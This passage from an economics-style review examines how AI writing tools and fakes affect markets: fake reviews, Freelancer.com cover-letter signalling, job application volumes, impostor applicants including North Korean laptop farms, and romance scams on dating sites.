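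The model's most important limitation is that it keeps products and their quality fixed and does not let sellers start or stop buying fake reviews. Honest sellers who earn 5% less have some reason to leave, as in Akerlof's market, or to lower their quality. He et al. also expect fake reviews to make it harder for good new sellers to establish themselves, because shoppers become wary of new products with high ratings. The finding that mistrust does shoppers little harm therefore holds only for the short run and for the degree of suspicion that shoppers reported in 2023. It may not hold if AI made most reviews fake.

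### Removal counts and the arrival of AI

Platforms' published counts of fake reviews include only the fakes they catch. Well before ChatGPT, Amazon told BuzzFeed News that inauthentic reviews made up less than 1% of the total in one month. An outside tool, ReviewMeta, labelled 9.1% of 58.5 million Amazon reviews "unnatural". Both figures can be right, because Amazon counted only the fakes it had identified, and an unnatural review is not necessarily fake. A rise in a platform's count could reflect either more fraud or better detection.

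The travel site Tripadvisor (2025) published one of the few counts of fake reviews that include AI-generated ones. It blocked or removed 2.7 million fraudulent reviews in 2024, just under 9% of the 31.1 million it received. Of the fraudulent reviews, 54% were what the company calls review boosting, in which owners, employees or other people connected to a business praise it. Another 360,000 removed reviews came from schemes that rewarded staff for positive reviews.

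Tripadvisor also removed 214,000 reviews that it judged to be AI-generated, or about 0.7% of the total. It said it did so partly to spare readers a "sea of sameness", which is a different complaint from fraud. A traveller who has a chatbot write up a real hotel stay is an AI-assisted participant, and the review may be truthful. Even if all 214,000 had been fraudulent, they would have equalled only 8% of the fraud that Tripadvisor caught. Neither figure includes AI-written reviews that its software missed, and AI writing has improved a great deal since 2024.

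AI should matter most where writing is a large part of the cost of a fake review. In the Facebook groups, it was a small part. A seller there spent $19.37 on a fake review of the $25 product that costs $15 to make, all of it on the product, taxes and fees. AI could save the reviewer some effort, and so might save some sellers the $6.24 commission, but it could not replace the purchase or the aged account. On a site that accepts reviews from people who have not bought anything through it, writing and accounts are most of the cost. An owner who could once invent a handful of guests can now invent hundreds, each with a different style, so AI is likely to do more damage on such sites than on Amazon.

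## Hiring-platform data: job applications before and after AI writing tools

Writing was nearly all the work of applying for a job on Freelancer.com but only a small part of what it took to post a fake Amazon review, so easier writing should matter far more for job applications. The applicants are real freelancers using their own accounts, and any damage comes from employers learning less from their cover letters.

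### How the platform works

Freelancer.com has more than 85 million registered users, and India supplies more of its freelancers than any other country. Applicants for a job submit a price, called a bid, and a cover letter, and the platform ranks them mainly by a reputation score based on past work and reviews. The employer can message applicants and hire one or none. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Anaïs Galdin says employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, almost all from people they have never worked with.

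In April 2023, Freelancer.com launched AI Bid Writer, which drafts a proposal in one click from the job description and the freelancer's profile. Only freelancers on the more expensive membership plans had access. They could edit the draft or send it unchanged, and employers could not see who had used the tool. ChatGPT had come out five months earlier, but using it meant copying text back and forth. The platform's click records cover only its own tool, so researchers cannot see who used ChatGPT.

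### Measuring a letter and the effort behind it

Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. They had a language model from Meta answer nine questions about each of some 1.6 million proposals, giving 0, 1 or 2 points per question. Five questions concerned customisation, such as whether the freelancer had read the post, grasped the goal and proposed a plan. The other four concerned generic quality, meaning relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. Customisation counted double:

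letter score = (18 ÷ 28) × (2 × customisation points + generic points)

Scores run from 0 to 18. A fluent, professional letter with no customisation scores 5.1, and the average before ChatGPT was 5.2. If a proposal was at least 96% identical to another by the same freelancer, it got no customisation points. On a small sample, the model's scores differed from a human grader's no more than two human graders' scores differed from each other.

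The study measured effort as the time between a freelancer's first click on a job post and the application. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half and the median was 42 seconds. The signal already took so little time to produce that a tool could undermine it by saving only a minute or two of work. About 30% of applications had no usable time measurement, often because the freelancer seemed to have read the post through other software.

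### What a good letter was worth

Before ChatGPT, a tailored letter was a sign of effort, and effort predicted good work. Employers paid for customisation but placed no detectable value on general writing quality. This pattern fits Spence's theory of costly signalling better than a taste for good prose, because a freelancer can send one polished letter to a hundred employers.

The next table compares the period before ChatGPT with jobs posted from late March to July 2024.

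| | Before ChatGPT | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average letter score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value to employers of a letter one standard deviation better | $26 | $15 |
| Value to employers of a reputation one standard deviation better | $28 | $46 |
| Extra chance of five-star completion for a letter one standard deviation better | 5 percentage points | none detectable |

Each dollar value is the cut in a bid that would raise an applicant's chances by the same amount. The completion result is based on 1,659 hires in 2024, compared with 8,185 before, but chance is unlikely to explain it. Even at the top of its margin of error, the 2024 link is less than a third as strong as the earlier one. Both figures cover only applicants who were hired, which probably makes the earlier link look weaker than it was.

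Proposals written with the platform's tool had an average score of 11.9, a level few freelancers had reached on their own. Among these proposals, those that freelancers spent more time on tended to score lower. Time spent still predicted five-star work in 2024, but employers could not see it and could no longer infer it from the proposal.

Letter scores on Freelancer.com became more spread out after AI writing tools arrived, whereas in the simplest version of pooling everyone sends the same letter. The standard deviation rose from 3.0 to 4.6, presumably because some freelancers used AI and others did not. Employers could still tell the letters apart, but the differences were less informative, and employers quickly gave them less weight. Before ChatGPT's release, a letter scoring 3 points higher raised an applicant's chance of being hired by 30% to 40%. That advantage began to shrink after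 the release and fell to about 10% after the platform launched its AI writing tool.

### A simulated market without informative letters

These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the lost signal, because AI also changed how freelancers work and perhaps which tasks employers outsource. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market before ChatGPT. Each freelancer in it has a cost of doing the job and an ability, both hidden from the employer, and chooses a bid and a level of effort on the application:

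expected gain = chance of getting the job × (bid − cost of doing the job) − cost of effort

cost of effort = effort² ÷ (2 × e^ability)

Effort is easier for more able freelancers, as in Spence's model. More effort produces a better letter on average, and employers weigh the letter against the applicant's price, reputation, country and response time.

The model estimates freelancers' ability from how much effort they make. It assumes that freelancers keep adding effort until the burden of a little more equals the gain. If two freelancers have the same to gain from extra effort and one spends twice as long, the model infers that effort is half as burdensome for that freelancer and assigns a higher ability. By this measure, employers would pay $97 more for a freelancer at the 80th percentile of ability than for one at the 20th. Abler freelancers also tend to have somewhat higher costs of doing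 a job, perhaps because they have better alternatives.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market with letters that carry no information. In the simulation, freelancers compete on price, and employers estimate each applicant's ability only from the average for applicants with similar visible characteristics. Every figure in the next table comes from this simulation.

| Simulated outcome | Change |
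|---|---|
| Hiring of freelancers in the top fifth by ability | −19% |
| Hiring of freelancers in the bottom fifth by ability | +14% |
| Average winning bid | −5% ($108 to $103) |
| Share of jobs filled, leaving out those employers abandon | −1.5% |
| Freelancers' gains from the market | −4% |
| Employers' gains from the market | up by less than 1% |
| Total gains | −1% |

Employers lose little because they get weaker freelancers at lower prices. Able freelancers with high costs lose the most. They had relied on good letters to justify their prices, and their hiring falls by 24%. If able freelancers had been cheaper, competition on price would have selected many of them anyway, so the result depends on a fairly weak correlation between ability and cost (0.19).

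The simulation probably overstates the change so far, since employers in 2024 would still pay somewhat more for an applicant with a better letter. It also assumes that AI doesn't change the work itself, although coding tools may have helped weaker freelancers most. "Ability" in the model means whatever makes careful applications easy to write. The completion data show that this is related to good work, but a skilled coder who hates writing applications would count as low-ability.

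Data from the actual market only loosely support the simulation. The average winning bid fell by 4.6% after ChatGPT's release, close to the simulated 5%. But the average of all bids also fell by 4.4%, so freelancers may have cut their prices for other reasons.

### The first months after the tool's launch

The economists Jingyi Cui, Gabriel Dias and Justin Ye looked more closely at the launch in *Signaling in the Age of AI* (revised November 2026). They analysed 5.8 million bids on 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post, which is cruder than Galdin and Silbert's scoring but does not rely on a language model.

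Access to the AI writing tool depended on a freelancer's membership plan, so changes in cover letters could be compared over the same months between freelancers who had the tool and those who didn't. About 65% of those with access tried it, and it wrote 17% of all letters after its launch. Using it raised tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations. Freelancers who had written the most generic letters gained the most, which narrowed the gap between careful and careless applicants.

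Narrower gaps in tailoring gave employers less information about applicants. The link between tailoring and callbacks, meaning private messages from the employer, fell by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The link with callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Some applicants in the second group may have used ChatGPT, but the finding also suggests that employers discounted everyone's letters, including those that freelancers had written entirely themselves. Employers who had hired on the platform shortly before the launch cut the weight they gave tailoring by about half, and those without that experience by just over a quarter.

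The effect was modest. Before the launch, a cover letter tailored one standard deviation better was associated with a callback rate about half a percentage point higher, compared with an average of around 7%. After the launch, the difference was about a quarter of a point. Even before the launch, employers were deciding mostly on other grounds.

Access to the tool did little to improve freelancers' prospects. The earlier version of the paper, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), reported that access raised callback rates. The revision estimates the gain at about 5% but describes it as not robust, since it could disappear if freelancers with and without access had been on slightly different trends. Over three-quarters of AI-drafted letters were sent within a minute. Freelancers won jobs more often with drafts they had edited for longer, but this may be because they put more work into applications for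 jobs that suited them.

As tailoring an application came to matter less, the link between reputation and callbacks became 22% stronger. Cui and colleagues found no discernible change in bids, wages or the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a finished project.

### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Both studies found that cover letters became less informative. They measure letters in different ways and look at partly different kinds of work, but they are not fully independent because both use Freelancer.com data from around the same launch.

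The two studies seem to disagree about the consequences, mainly because they measure different ones. Cui and colleagues track market totals, and the totals in Galdin and Silbert's simulation also barely move. A 1.5% fall in hiring would be hard to see in weekly figures that fluctuate. The large simulated changes are in which freelancers get hired. Cui and colleagues do not measure ability, so such a change could occur without showing up in their data.

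Their data also cover only five months after the launch, and they describe their welfare results as preliminary. Employers could use the reputation score instead of the letters, and with dozens of applicants per job, most could find someone acceptable. But filling a job is easier than finding the best person for it. In Galdin and Silbert's model, employers still see reputation after the letters stop being informative, but it is a poor guide to ability. Reputation can therefore keep a market running without replacing the information about ability that the letters gave.

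Galdin and Silbert's data, which run to July 2024, show no sign that the market was breaking down. Employers filled 3% fewer of their posted jobs than before ChatGPT, and the completion rate was 1% lower. Either the shift towards less able freelancers is smaller than the simulation suggests, or weaker freelancers with AI tools now finish jobs they would once have botched. The data are not enough to tell which. The loss of information seems well established, but the large shift in who gets hired remains a prediction.

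### What the shift to reputation means for newcomers

Newcomers used to be able to compete by writing a good cover letter. Galdin and Silbert's estimates imply, by a rough calculation, that an applicant whose reputation was one standard deviation below a rival's needed a letter about 1.1 standard deviations better to make up for it before ChatGPT, and about 3.1 standard deviations better in 2024. An average letter improved by 3.1 standard deviations would score nearly 22 on a scale that ends at 18, so an ordinary applicant could no longer close the gap by writing. Bidding lower would still work, but the bid would have to be $46 lower, in a market where the average winning bid was $108.

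Longer applicant lists probably explain part of this. The average job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, while the number employers seriously considered rose only from about 12 to 17. The platform lists freelancers with strong reputations first, so an employer who reads only the top of a long list will favour them even if letters are as informative as before.

Newcomers also face more competition from each other. Applications from people who had never won a job on the platform rose from fewer than 4 per job to 13, while applications from everyone else only doubled. In the simulation without informative letters, employers hire newcomers 6.7% less often, freelancers with a short or poor record 7.5% less often, and freelancers with the strongest reputations 2.2% more often.

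Cui and colleagues' estimates imply a smaller penalty in the first months. Before the launch, freelancers on the plans that later got the tool had an average reputation score of 0.77, compared with 0.59 for the others. After the launch, the callback advantage from a gap of that size grew by only about 0.2 percentage points, and reputation gained no weight in the final hiring decision.

Newcomers on such platforms already pay the kind of dues Friedman and Resnick described. Galdin and Silbert estimate that over a quarter of freelancers behave as if they would pay to get a job, and suggest this is because early jobs build a reputation. If cover letters no longer help, newcomers will probably have to accept even lower pay for their first few jobs, which is easier for those with savings or low living costs. Galdin and Silbert recommend contracts that encourage short exploratory hiring, which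 would let unknown freelancers show good work directly.

### Application volumes in ordinary hiring

For ordinary jobs, as opposed to one-off coding tasks, the best recent figures come from companies that sell recruiting software. Their customers are not a random sample of employers, and the companies benefit when application numbers look overwhelming. But they count actual applications rather than asking recruiters for their impressions.

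The longest series is from the software company Ashby. Perry (2026), in *Recruiter Productivity*, analysed 109 million applications and found that employers received 121 per hire in early 2021, 319 at the peak in late 2024 and 291 in early 2026. Employ, another vendor, counted 258 applications per job in 2025, up from 207 in 2024, according to HR Dive. Greenhouse's figure is almost the same, at 254 per job, according to Royle (2026) in *For every 10 jobs, there are 2,539 applicants*. Greenhouse's chief executive says most applicants apply to the same famous companies, so a typical small firm may get far fewer applications.

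AI can account for only part of this increase. Ashby's figures were already rising in 2022, before ChatGPT, and they have slipped since late 2024 even though the tools have improved. Fewer openings also mean more applicants for each one, and Gem's *The 2026 recruiting benchmarks report is almost here* puts hiring 30% below its 2021 level. Applications on LinkedIn rose by 45% in a year, according to a 2025 New York Times report that Cui and colleagues cite, and many observers blamed AI. None of these sources separates the effect of AI from the others. Cui and colleagues saw no large jump in applications after AI Bid Writer appeared, but Freelancer.com limits how many bids a member can send each month, which restricts how much a time-saving tool can increase applications.

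The counts are also of applications, and the number of applicants may have grown much less. If every job seeker applies to twice as many jobs, employers receive twice as many applications on average, but no more people are looking for work. An application used to be some evidence of interest, because people with limited time chose jobs they wanted. Judd Kessler, a Wharton economist, writes in Knowledge at Wharton that AI is changing how applicants signal both their interest in a job and their quality. Some of the extra applications may also come from fake applicants, which Ashby's customers say are becoming more common.

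### How employers have coped

Employers have continued to hire strangers as applications have increased. In Perry's data, people who applied directly made up 52% of hires in early 2026, up from 38% in early 2021, while referrals fell to about 17%. The screening-cost model predicts the opposite, that employers will fall back on people they know when a pool is full of unsuitable candidates. Recruiters averaged 7.3 hires each per quarter, up from a low of 4.5 in early 2023.

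Sorting letters and CVs still takes little staff time compared with the rest of hiring. If a recruiter spends one minute on each application, the 170 extra applications per hire since 2021 add just under three hours, though software has probably removed some of that work. Interviews for one technical hire took 23.3 hours of staff time in early 2026, up from 18.0 in 2021.

Perry reports that interview hours rose sharply in 2022 and have been stable since mid-2023, so most of the increase came before AI-written applications became common. A weaker job market, in which employers can be choosier, explains this timing better than a move to signals that are harder to fake with AI. More recently, a smaller share of applications has led to an interview, about 4% in early 2026 compared with 7% to 8% in 2021, and the people interviewed were more likely to get an offer. This suggests that the first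 screening works at least as well as before, although employers could also now be screening out good applicants along with bad ones, and nobody counts the good applicants they reject.

Evidence on hiring speed is mixed. Ashby's measures of hiring time have been steady since 2023, and Employ's average time to fill a job fell from 67.7 days to 63.5 in 2025. An executive at the job site Indeed told Axios (2026) that filling a role takes almost 25% longer than before the pandemic. These claims can all be true because they measure change from different years.

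It is harder to tell whether employers now hire worse people. Employ reports that 84.6% of new hires were still in their jobs after three months in 2025, down from 93.9% the year before. But it also reports that first-year turnover halved to 12.1%. The two numbers can't describe the same group of people, because if about 15% leave within three months, at least that many leave within the year.

### Letters for entry-level jobs

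An experiment in the Netherlands gives more direct evidence from ordinary employment, where applicants have no public star rating. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues recruited 137 students who were close to graduating. Each wrote a letter for a real entry-level job description from Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo, and a randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT. Recruiters from the four companies graded the letters without knowing about the two groups, and said how likely they were to invite each applicant to an interview.

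ChatGPT raised the letters' grades by about 0.2 standard deviations, and weaker applicants gained most, as on Freelancer.com. It did not lead to more interview invitations. The recruiters cared most about the applicant's motivation and the clarity of the letter. ChatGPT mainly improved standard parts such as the introduction and conclusion. It did not improve the section on motivation, even though students repeatedly asked it for help there. It cut grammatical errors by 39% but used longer words, so the letters were no clearer overall.

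Employers in such a market have less information to fall back on than those on Freelancer.com, since most applicants have little work history. Using a model based on their results, Abbas Nejad and colleagues estimate that AI letters could reduce the output of matches between workers and firms by up to 0.8%, close to the 1% loss in Galdin and Silbert's simulation. In laboratory tests reported in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) also found that screening accuracy falls by 4% to 9% when applicants can use ChatGPT.

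The Dutch students competed for a prize, with an hour to work and access to GPT-3.5, the free model in spring 2024. Current models write much better and can draw on everything an applicant has told them, so the section on motivation may no longer be reliable. If it isn't, employers would learn very little from a first-time job seeker's letter and would have to judge by grades, the name of the university or an interview.

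## Surveys, complaints and court cases: fake job applicants and fake dating profiles

The freelancers on Freelancer.com whose cover letters lost their value were real people working under their own names. An employer who hires an invented applicant has a different problem, which platform data cannot measure because a successful impostor looks like any other hire in the records. Surveys, court cases and, for dating, victims' complaints provide some of the missing evidence.

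### What job candidates admit

In spring 2025, the research firm Gartner (2025) surveyed 3,000 job candidates. Six percent admitted to interview fraud, meaning they had posed as someone else in an interview or had someone else pose as them. With that many respondents, the margin of error is less than one percentage point, so the main uncertainty is whether people answered truthfully.

Some candidates who took part in impersonation probably didn't admit it. Direct questions seemed to undercount AI use in Sehgal and colleagues' study, and impersonation is more serious to admit. But careless answers can inflate estimates of rare behaviour. If 5% of respondents clicked at random and half of them chose "yes", they would account for 2.5 of the 6 percentage points. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 6%.

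The survey also counts people, not interviews. A candidate who once asked a friend to take a technical interview counts the same as a professional impostor who does it every week. Most of the 6% are presumably real job seekers who borrowed someone else's skills, so they say little about invented applicants. (The same press release contains Gartner's one-in-four forecast for 2028, without a method.)

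AI-assisted applicants are much more common. In another Gartner survey, of 3,290 candidates, 39% said they had used AI while applying. Of these, 29% (about 11% of all candidates) had used it to write answers to assessment questions. This figure is arguably more worrying than the one for cover letters, because assessments are one of the signals that are harder to fake, and employers could turn to them as letters lose their value.

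In a third Gartner survey, only half of candidates trusted that the jobs they were applying for were legitimate. 62% said they would be more likely to apply if an employer required in-person interviews, though saying so takes less effort than travelling to one.

### What hiring managers say they have met

The career site Resume Genius surveyed hiring managers in March 2025, and about 17% said they had met candidates who used deepfake technology in video interviews, according to Morse (2025), in *Job applicants are using deepfake AI to trick recruiters*. This is easy to misread as the share of candidates who are fake. A manager needs to meet only one deepfake to answer yes, and managers interview many people:

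share of managers who have met one = 1 − (1 − share of interviews that are fake)^(interviews per manager)

The survey result is compatible with very different shares of fake interviews, depending on how many interviews each manager has held.

| Interviews per manager | Share of fake interviews that would produce 17% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8% |
| 50 | 0.37% |
| 200 | 0.09% |

The calculation assumes that deepfakes are spread evenly. They probably cluster in remote software jobs. If so, a few managers have met many of them, and the overall share would be somewhat higher than the table suggests.

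False suspicions accumulate in the same way. If each manager has held 50 interviews and wrongly suspects one genuine candidate in 270, about 17% of managers will report a deepfake even if none exists. Managers can easily make this mistake, because a poor connection can also put a speaker's lips out of step with the sound. They will also have missed the most convincing fakes, and nobody has measured how often either error occurs.

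One interview that Morse describes is more persuasive. Dawid Moczadło, co-founder of the security company Vidoc, noticed that a candidate's sound and picture did not match and that the shading on his skin looked wrong. He asked the candidate to hold a hand in front of his face, which could disrupt a face filter, and the candidate refused. Moczadło used to assume that people with odd video had a broken camera. Now he ends the interview if a candidate won't show a real picture, and he pays candidates to spend at least a day in the office before he hires them. An honest candidate with a bad webcam now faces suspicion because of impostors, which is an example of the mistrust effect.

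### How a security company arrives at its figure

The highest figures for fake applicants come from companies that sell protection against them. Pindrop, which sells deepfake detection, advertised for a senior back-end developer and used its own technology to examine the 827 applicants. It judged that about 100 of them, or roughly 12.5%, had applied under fake identities.

A deepfake detector needs a voice or a face, and a company is unlikely to have interviewed all 827 applicants, so Pindrop must have judged most of them on other signs. Morse does not explain what counted as a fake identity. This matters because false positives can greatly inflate the share of fakes. Under the correction used in the bot studies, the true share would be about 8% if Pindrop's checks caught 95% of fakes and wrongly flagged 5% of genuine applicants, and about 3% if they wrongly flagged 10%.

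Even a perfect count would cover only one remote software job at one company, and the best-documented impostors apply for remote software jobs. Morse also mentions a startup founder who believed that about 95% of the résumés he received came from North Koreans posing as Americans. The founder may be right about his own applicants, but his company was unusual enough to make the news, so his estimate may not apply to other employers.

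Figures for a vendor's clients have a further bias, because companies tend to buy protection after having trouble. Suppose 1,000 employers each receive the same number of applications, and 40% of applicants are fake at 50 of them and 1% at the other 950. If only those 50 hire a security vendor, the vendor can truthfully announce that 40% of its clients' applicants are fake, although the share across all employers is about 3%.

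Vendors also tend to blame fake applicants for changes in hiring. In AARP's *A Flood of Phony Job Applicants Is Creating Hiring Havoc*, the head of a scam-protection company says that a vacancy that once drew 20 applicants a week might now draw 500 to 1,000 because AI has made it easy for scammers to apply, and that employers are increasingly hiring through their personal networks. In Perry's data, the increase in applicants is much smaller and the share of hires made through referrals is falling.

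### The North Korean cases

Court records are much better evidence that invented employees exist. For several years, North Korea has sent software developers abroad, mainly to China and Russia, to get remote jobs at foreign companies and send their pay home. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, one such operation ran from about 2021 until October 2024. Workers applied under the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans. When a company hired a worker, it sent a laptop to what it thought was the employee's home. An American accomplice kept the laptop running there, in what prosecutors call a laptop farm, so the worker could use it from overseas. Shell companies received the pay and passed much of it on.

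Similar cases have reached sentencing, with these results:

| Defendants | US companies deceived | Money | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | More than 100 | More than $5 million for North Korea | 9 years; 7 years 8 months |
| Oleksandr Didenko, who sold stolen identities | 40 | Agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million | 5 years |
| Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince, in separate schemes | Almost 70 in total | $1.2 million in total for North Korea | 18 months each |

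The figures for Didenko come from the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income*, and those for Knoot and Prince from CyberScoop's *American duo sentenced for hosting laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*. Fortune (2025) also describes the case of a woman named Chapman, which authorities called one of the largest of its kind. She charged the North Koreans $176,850 for her help.

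The operation in the Wang case earned about $50,000 per deceived company, and the six people who ran it in the US received nearly $700,000, or about 14% of the revenue. As a rough estimate, if each application cost $10 in labour, one success in about 4,300 would cover both the labour and the accomplices' share. The operation was already profitable with people writing the applications. AI can write the letters and disguise a face, but it cannot receive a laptop at an American address. The accomplices are therefore probably harder to scale up, and American police can arrest them.

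Besides wages, the companies in the Wang case alone lost at least $3 million to legal fees, network repairs and other damage, about $30,000 per company. A worker overseas also took files from a Californian defence contractor, including technical data under military export controls.

Impostor employees existed before generative AI. Cliff Jurkiewicz told AARP that his software company hired an engineer in 2012 who was secretly passing her work to relatives overseas while holding three or four jobs. His senior engineers noticed that her code came in several different styles. Repairing the code held the company back for about six months.

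These cases involved a few hundred companies, and estimates of the total are much rougher. AARP quotes a United Nations estimate that North Korean IT workers earn up to $600 million a year. If the Wang case is typical, at $50,000 per company, that would mean up to about 12,000 deceived companies a year. This number is alarming for firms that hire remote developers, but very small beside the millions of people American employers hire every month.

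### Reported losses to romance scams

Fake dating profiles leave a larger trail, because many victims lose money and some report it. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the agency's internet crime centre, gives these totals for confidence and romance scams:

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 17,823 | $653 million |
| 2024 | 17,910 | $672 million |
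| 2025 | 23,159 | $929 million |

The FTC (2026) reports that losses to romance scams rose by 22% in 2025 to $1.48 billion. (Its notice prints "million", evidently a mistake, since losses in the first nine months alone exceeded $1.16 billion, according to Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion*.) The FTC pools reports from nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies, so adding its total to the FBI's would probably count some losses twice.

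A few very large losses dominate these totals. In the third quarter of 2025, about 11,200 people reported to the FTC that they had lost a total of $398 million. The average loss was roughly $35,500, but the median was $2,218. A handful of such losses can therefore change the annual total even if the number of people who meet a fake profile stays the same.

Only 4.8% of people who experienced mass-market fraud reported it, according to a 2021 study cited by the FTC (PPC Land, 2026). When so few victims report, a small change in their willingness to do so can look like a large change in fraud. If the share who complained rose from 4.8% to 6.2% and the amount of fraud stayed the same, complaints would rise by 29%, which is the increase the FBI recorded for romance scams in 2025. Complaints of harassment and stalking rose by 85% that year, so some of the growth in romance scam complaints may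 reflect more reporting.

Victims may also not know they are victims. In 2025, the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as targets of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them were unaware of the scam.

Several organisations try to correct for unreported losses. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates total losses at about 7.1 times the sum reported in FBI complaints. Its figures for cryptocurrency and AI-enabled fraud are also about 7.1 times the reported ones, so it appears to apply one multiplier to everything. For romance scams, that would give $6.6 billion. A single multiplier is hard to justify, because people who lose $100,000 are presumably more likely to complain than people who lose $100, and embarrassment may make romance scam victims less likely to report than others.

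The complaint totals are also a poor guide to how much of the harm from romance scams dating apps account for. Nearly 60% of people who lost money to a romance scam in 2025 said it began on social media, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026), so at most about 40% began on dating apps. The FBI's category also includes scams in which a caller pretends to be a relative in distress. On the other hand, the FBI gives each complaint only one crime type, so a fake romance that ends in a bogus investment may count as investment fraud, a category with $8.6 billion in losses.

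Complaints are an even poorer guide to the role of AI. Only 626 of the FBI's 23,159 romance complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $19 million, or 2% of the total. A victim who chatted with convincing software would have no reason to mention AI, and participants in Gressel and colleagues' experiment trusted the AI more than the human. The FBI says many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI may be involved.

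### When fake profiles sell subscriptions

Dating companies can profit from fake profiles. Ashley Madison, a site for people seeking affairs, generally required men to pay to exchange messages. Hackers published its internal data in 2015. In December 2016, its operator paid $1.6 million to settle charges by the FTC and a group of states, including that its staff had created fake female profiles to turn men into paying members. Each convincing fake could bring in revenue directly, so the company had little reason to stop until someone outside found out.

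Scammers created the fake profiles on Match.com, and the dispute was about how the company used them. When a free member received a message, Match emailed an advertisement with a line such as "You caught his eye", and the member had to subscribe to read the message. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2019), Match's fraud system flagged senders and held back their messages to paying subscribers until staff had reviewed them. Until mid-2018, Match delivered the same senders' messages to free members immediately, along with the advertisement. The company later confirmed that about 88% of the accounts whose messages it had held back were fraudulent.

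Between June 2016 and May 2018, Match delivered about 4 million such messages to 2.25 million free members, and more than 250,000 of them subscribed within a day of receiving one. At the complaint's price of $72 for a three-month plan, those subscriptions would have been worth about $18 million. Some of these people would have subscribed anyway, but the complaint has no comparison group to show how many. A more innocent possible reason for treating the two groups differently is that free members couldn't read a scammer's message. But anyone who subscribed before the review was finished lost that protection.

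The FTC alleged that as many as 25% to 30% of the people who registered with Match each day were scammers. Match Group replied in *Match Responds to FTC lawsuit* (2019) that "Fraud isn't good for business" and that it removed 96% of improper accounts within a day. Both claims can be true. If 30 of every 100 new accounts are fraudulent and 96% of those are removed within a day, fewer than 2% of the remaining accounts are fraudulent. But scammers write to far more people than genuine members do, and in some months more than half of the instant-message approaches and "favorites" came from accounts that Match had identified as fraudulent. How much fraud members noticed would have depended on the messages they received rather than the share of fraudulent accounts.

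No court decided whether the allegations were true. In March 2022, Judge Ed Kinkeade dismissed the claims about fraudulent messages under Section 230, a US law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. He reasoned that any message automatically triggered the advertisements, and that the FTC had not alleged that Match created the fake accounts, according to Goldman's *Quick Links from the Past Year, Part 7 (Section 230)*. The ruling also barred the FTC from recovering the $844 million it sought, according to Global Dating Insights' *Match Group Avoid $844 Million Fine For Defrauding Customers*. In 2025 Match paid $14 million to settle the remaining claims, which concerned a misleading guarantee, locked accounts and a difficult cancellation process. It admitted no liability, according to MediaPost's *Match Group Settles With FTC For $14M, Promises Simple Cancellation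 Method*.

Both sites charged people when someone seemed interested in them, before they could find out whether that person existed. A fake profile can therefore bring in a payment from someone who would never have paid otherwise, so the site loses no renewals if that customer leaves. The site loses money when genuine subscribers become disillusioned and leave early. Fakes should therefore be most profitable for an app with many free members and few loyal subscribers. An app that depends on renewals or on recommendations from friends has much more reason to remove them.

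### Are fakes driving people away from Tinder?

Akerlof's model suggests that dating apps should be among the first places where fakes drive out genuine members. Match Group (2026), which owns Tinder, Hinge and several other apps, reported that its paying users fell by 6% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, to 13.3 million. Tinder's daily users fell by 4%.

Fake profiles alone are a poor explanation for these numbers. Hinge's monthly users grew by 13% over the same period, although the same scammers and AI tools can reach both apps. Match Group's revenue per paying user also rose by 6%, almost exactly offsetting the loss of payers, so higher prices may have driven some payers away. Tinder's decline was its smallest in ten quarters. Stricter face checks may have won people back, but the company also changed its recommendation algorithm, added features and rebranded the app, and the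 overall totals cannot separate these effects. Removing fake accounts may also lower an app's user count while its genuine membership is stable.

Match Group could answer the question with data it already holds, because it knows which accounts it removed as fake and who had matched or chatted with them. If fakes drive people away, members who met more of them should cancel sooner than similar members who met fewer. This comparison could mislead, because scammers choose their targets, and lonely or wealthy members might differ from others in how long they stay. A better test would be to introduce face checks in some countries before others and compare how many existing, verified members renew. Exit surveys would help less, since people who met no one they liked can't easily tell whether fake profiles or bad luck was the cause.

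### Why cases do not add up to a rate

Court records and complaints can establish that invented applicants get jobs at large companies, how they do it and what their victims lose. The number of cases and complaints, however, mostly depends on who was looking. The FBI found "dozens" of companies with North Korean employees through complaints, while prosecutors found more than 100 in the Wang case alone, so many employers either hadn't noticed or hadn't told the FBI's complaint centre. In the five months to May 2026, the Justice Department secured eight sentences of American laptop hosts as part of a campaign against such helpers. The number of sentences could rise even while the number of impostors fell. The workers overseas rarely appear in court. In the Wang case, eight other defendants were still at large when the judge sentenced the two men.

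Measuring how common fakes are would require checking people whom nobody suspects. Researchers could draw 2,000 applicants at random from many employers and confirm each one's identity in person. If 1% turned out to be fake, the margin of error would be about 0.4 percentage points, which is far more precise than anything now available for hiring. Applicants who refused or vanished would be hard to classify, because some would be impostors and others would just resent the check. A dating company could check random accounts in a similar way, as Twitter did every quarter, and could also let outsiders review its reviewers' decisions, which Twitter did not.

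## Experiments: whether people can spot synthetic participants and whom they trust

Victims who complain to the FBI and hiring managers who answer surveys can only report the fakes they noticed. In an experiment, researchers know who is fake. They can also show fakes to only some people and compare how the two groups behave. The stakes are artificial, however, and nobody in these studies lost their savings or hired an impostor.

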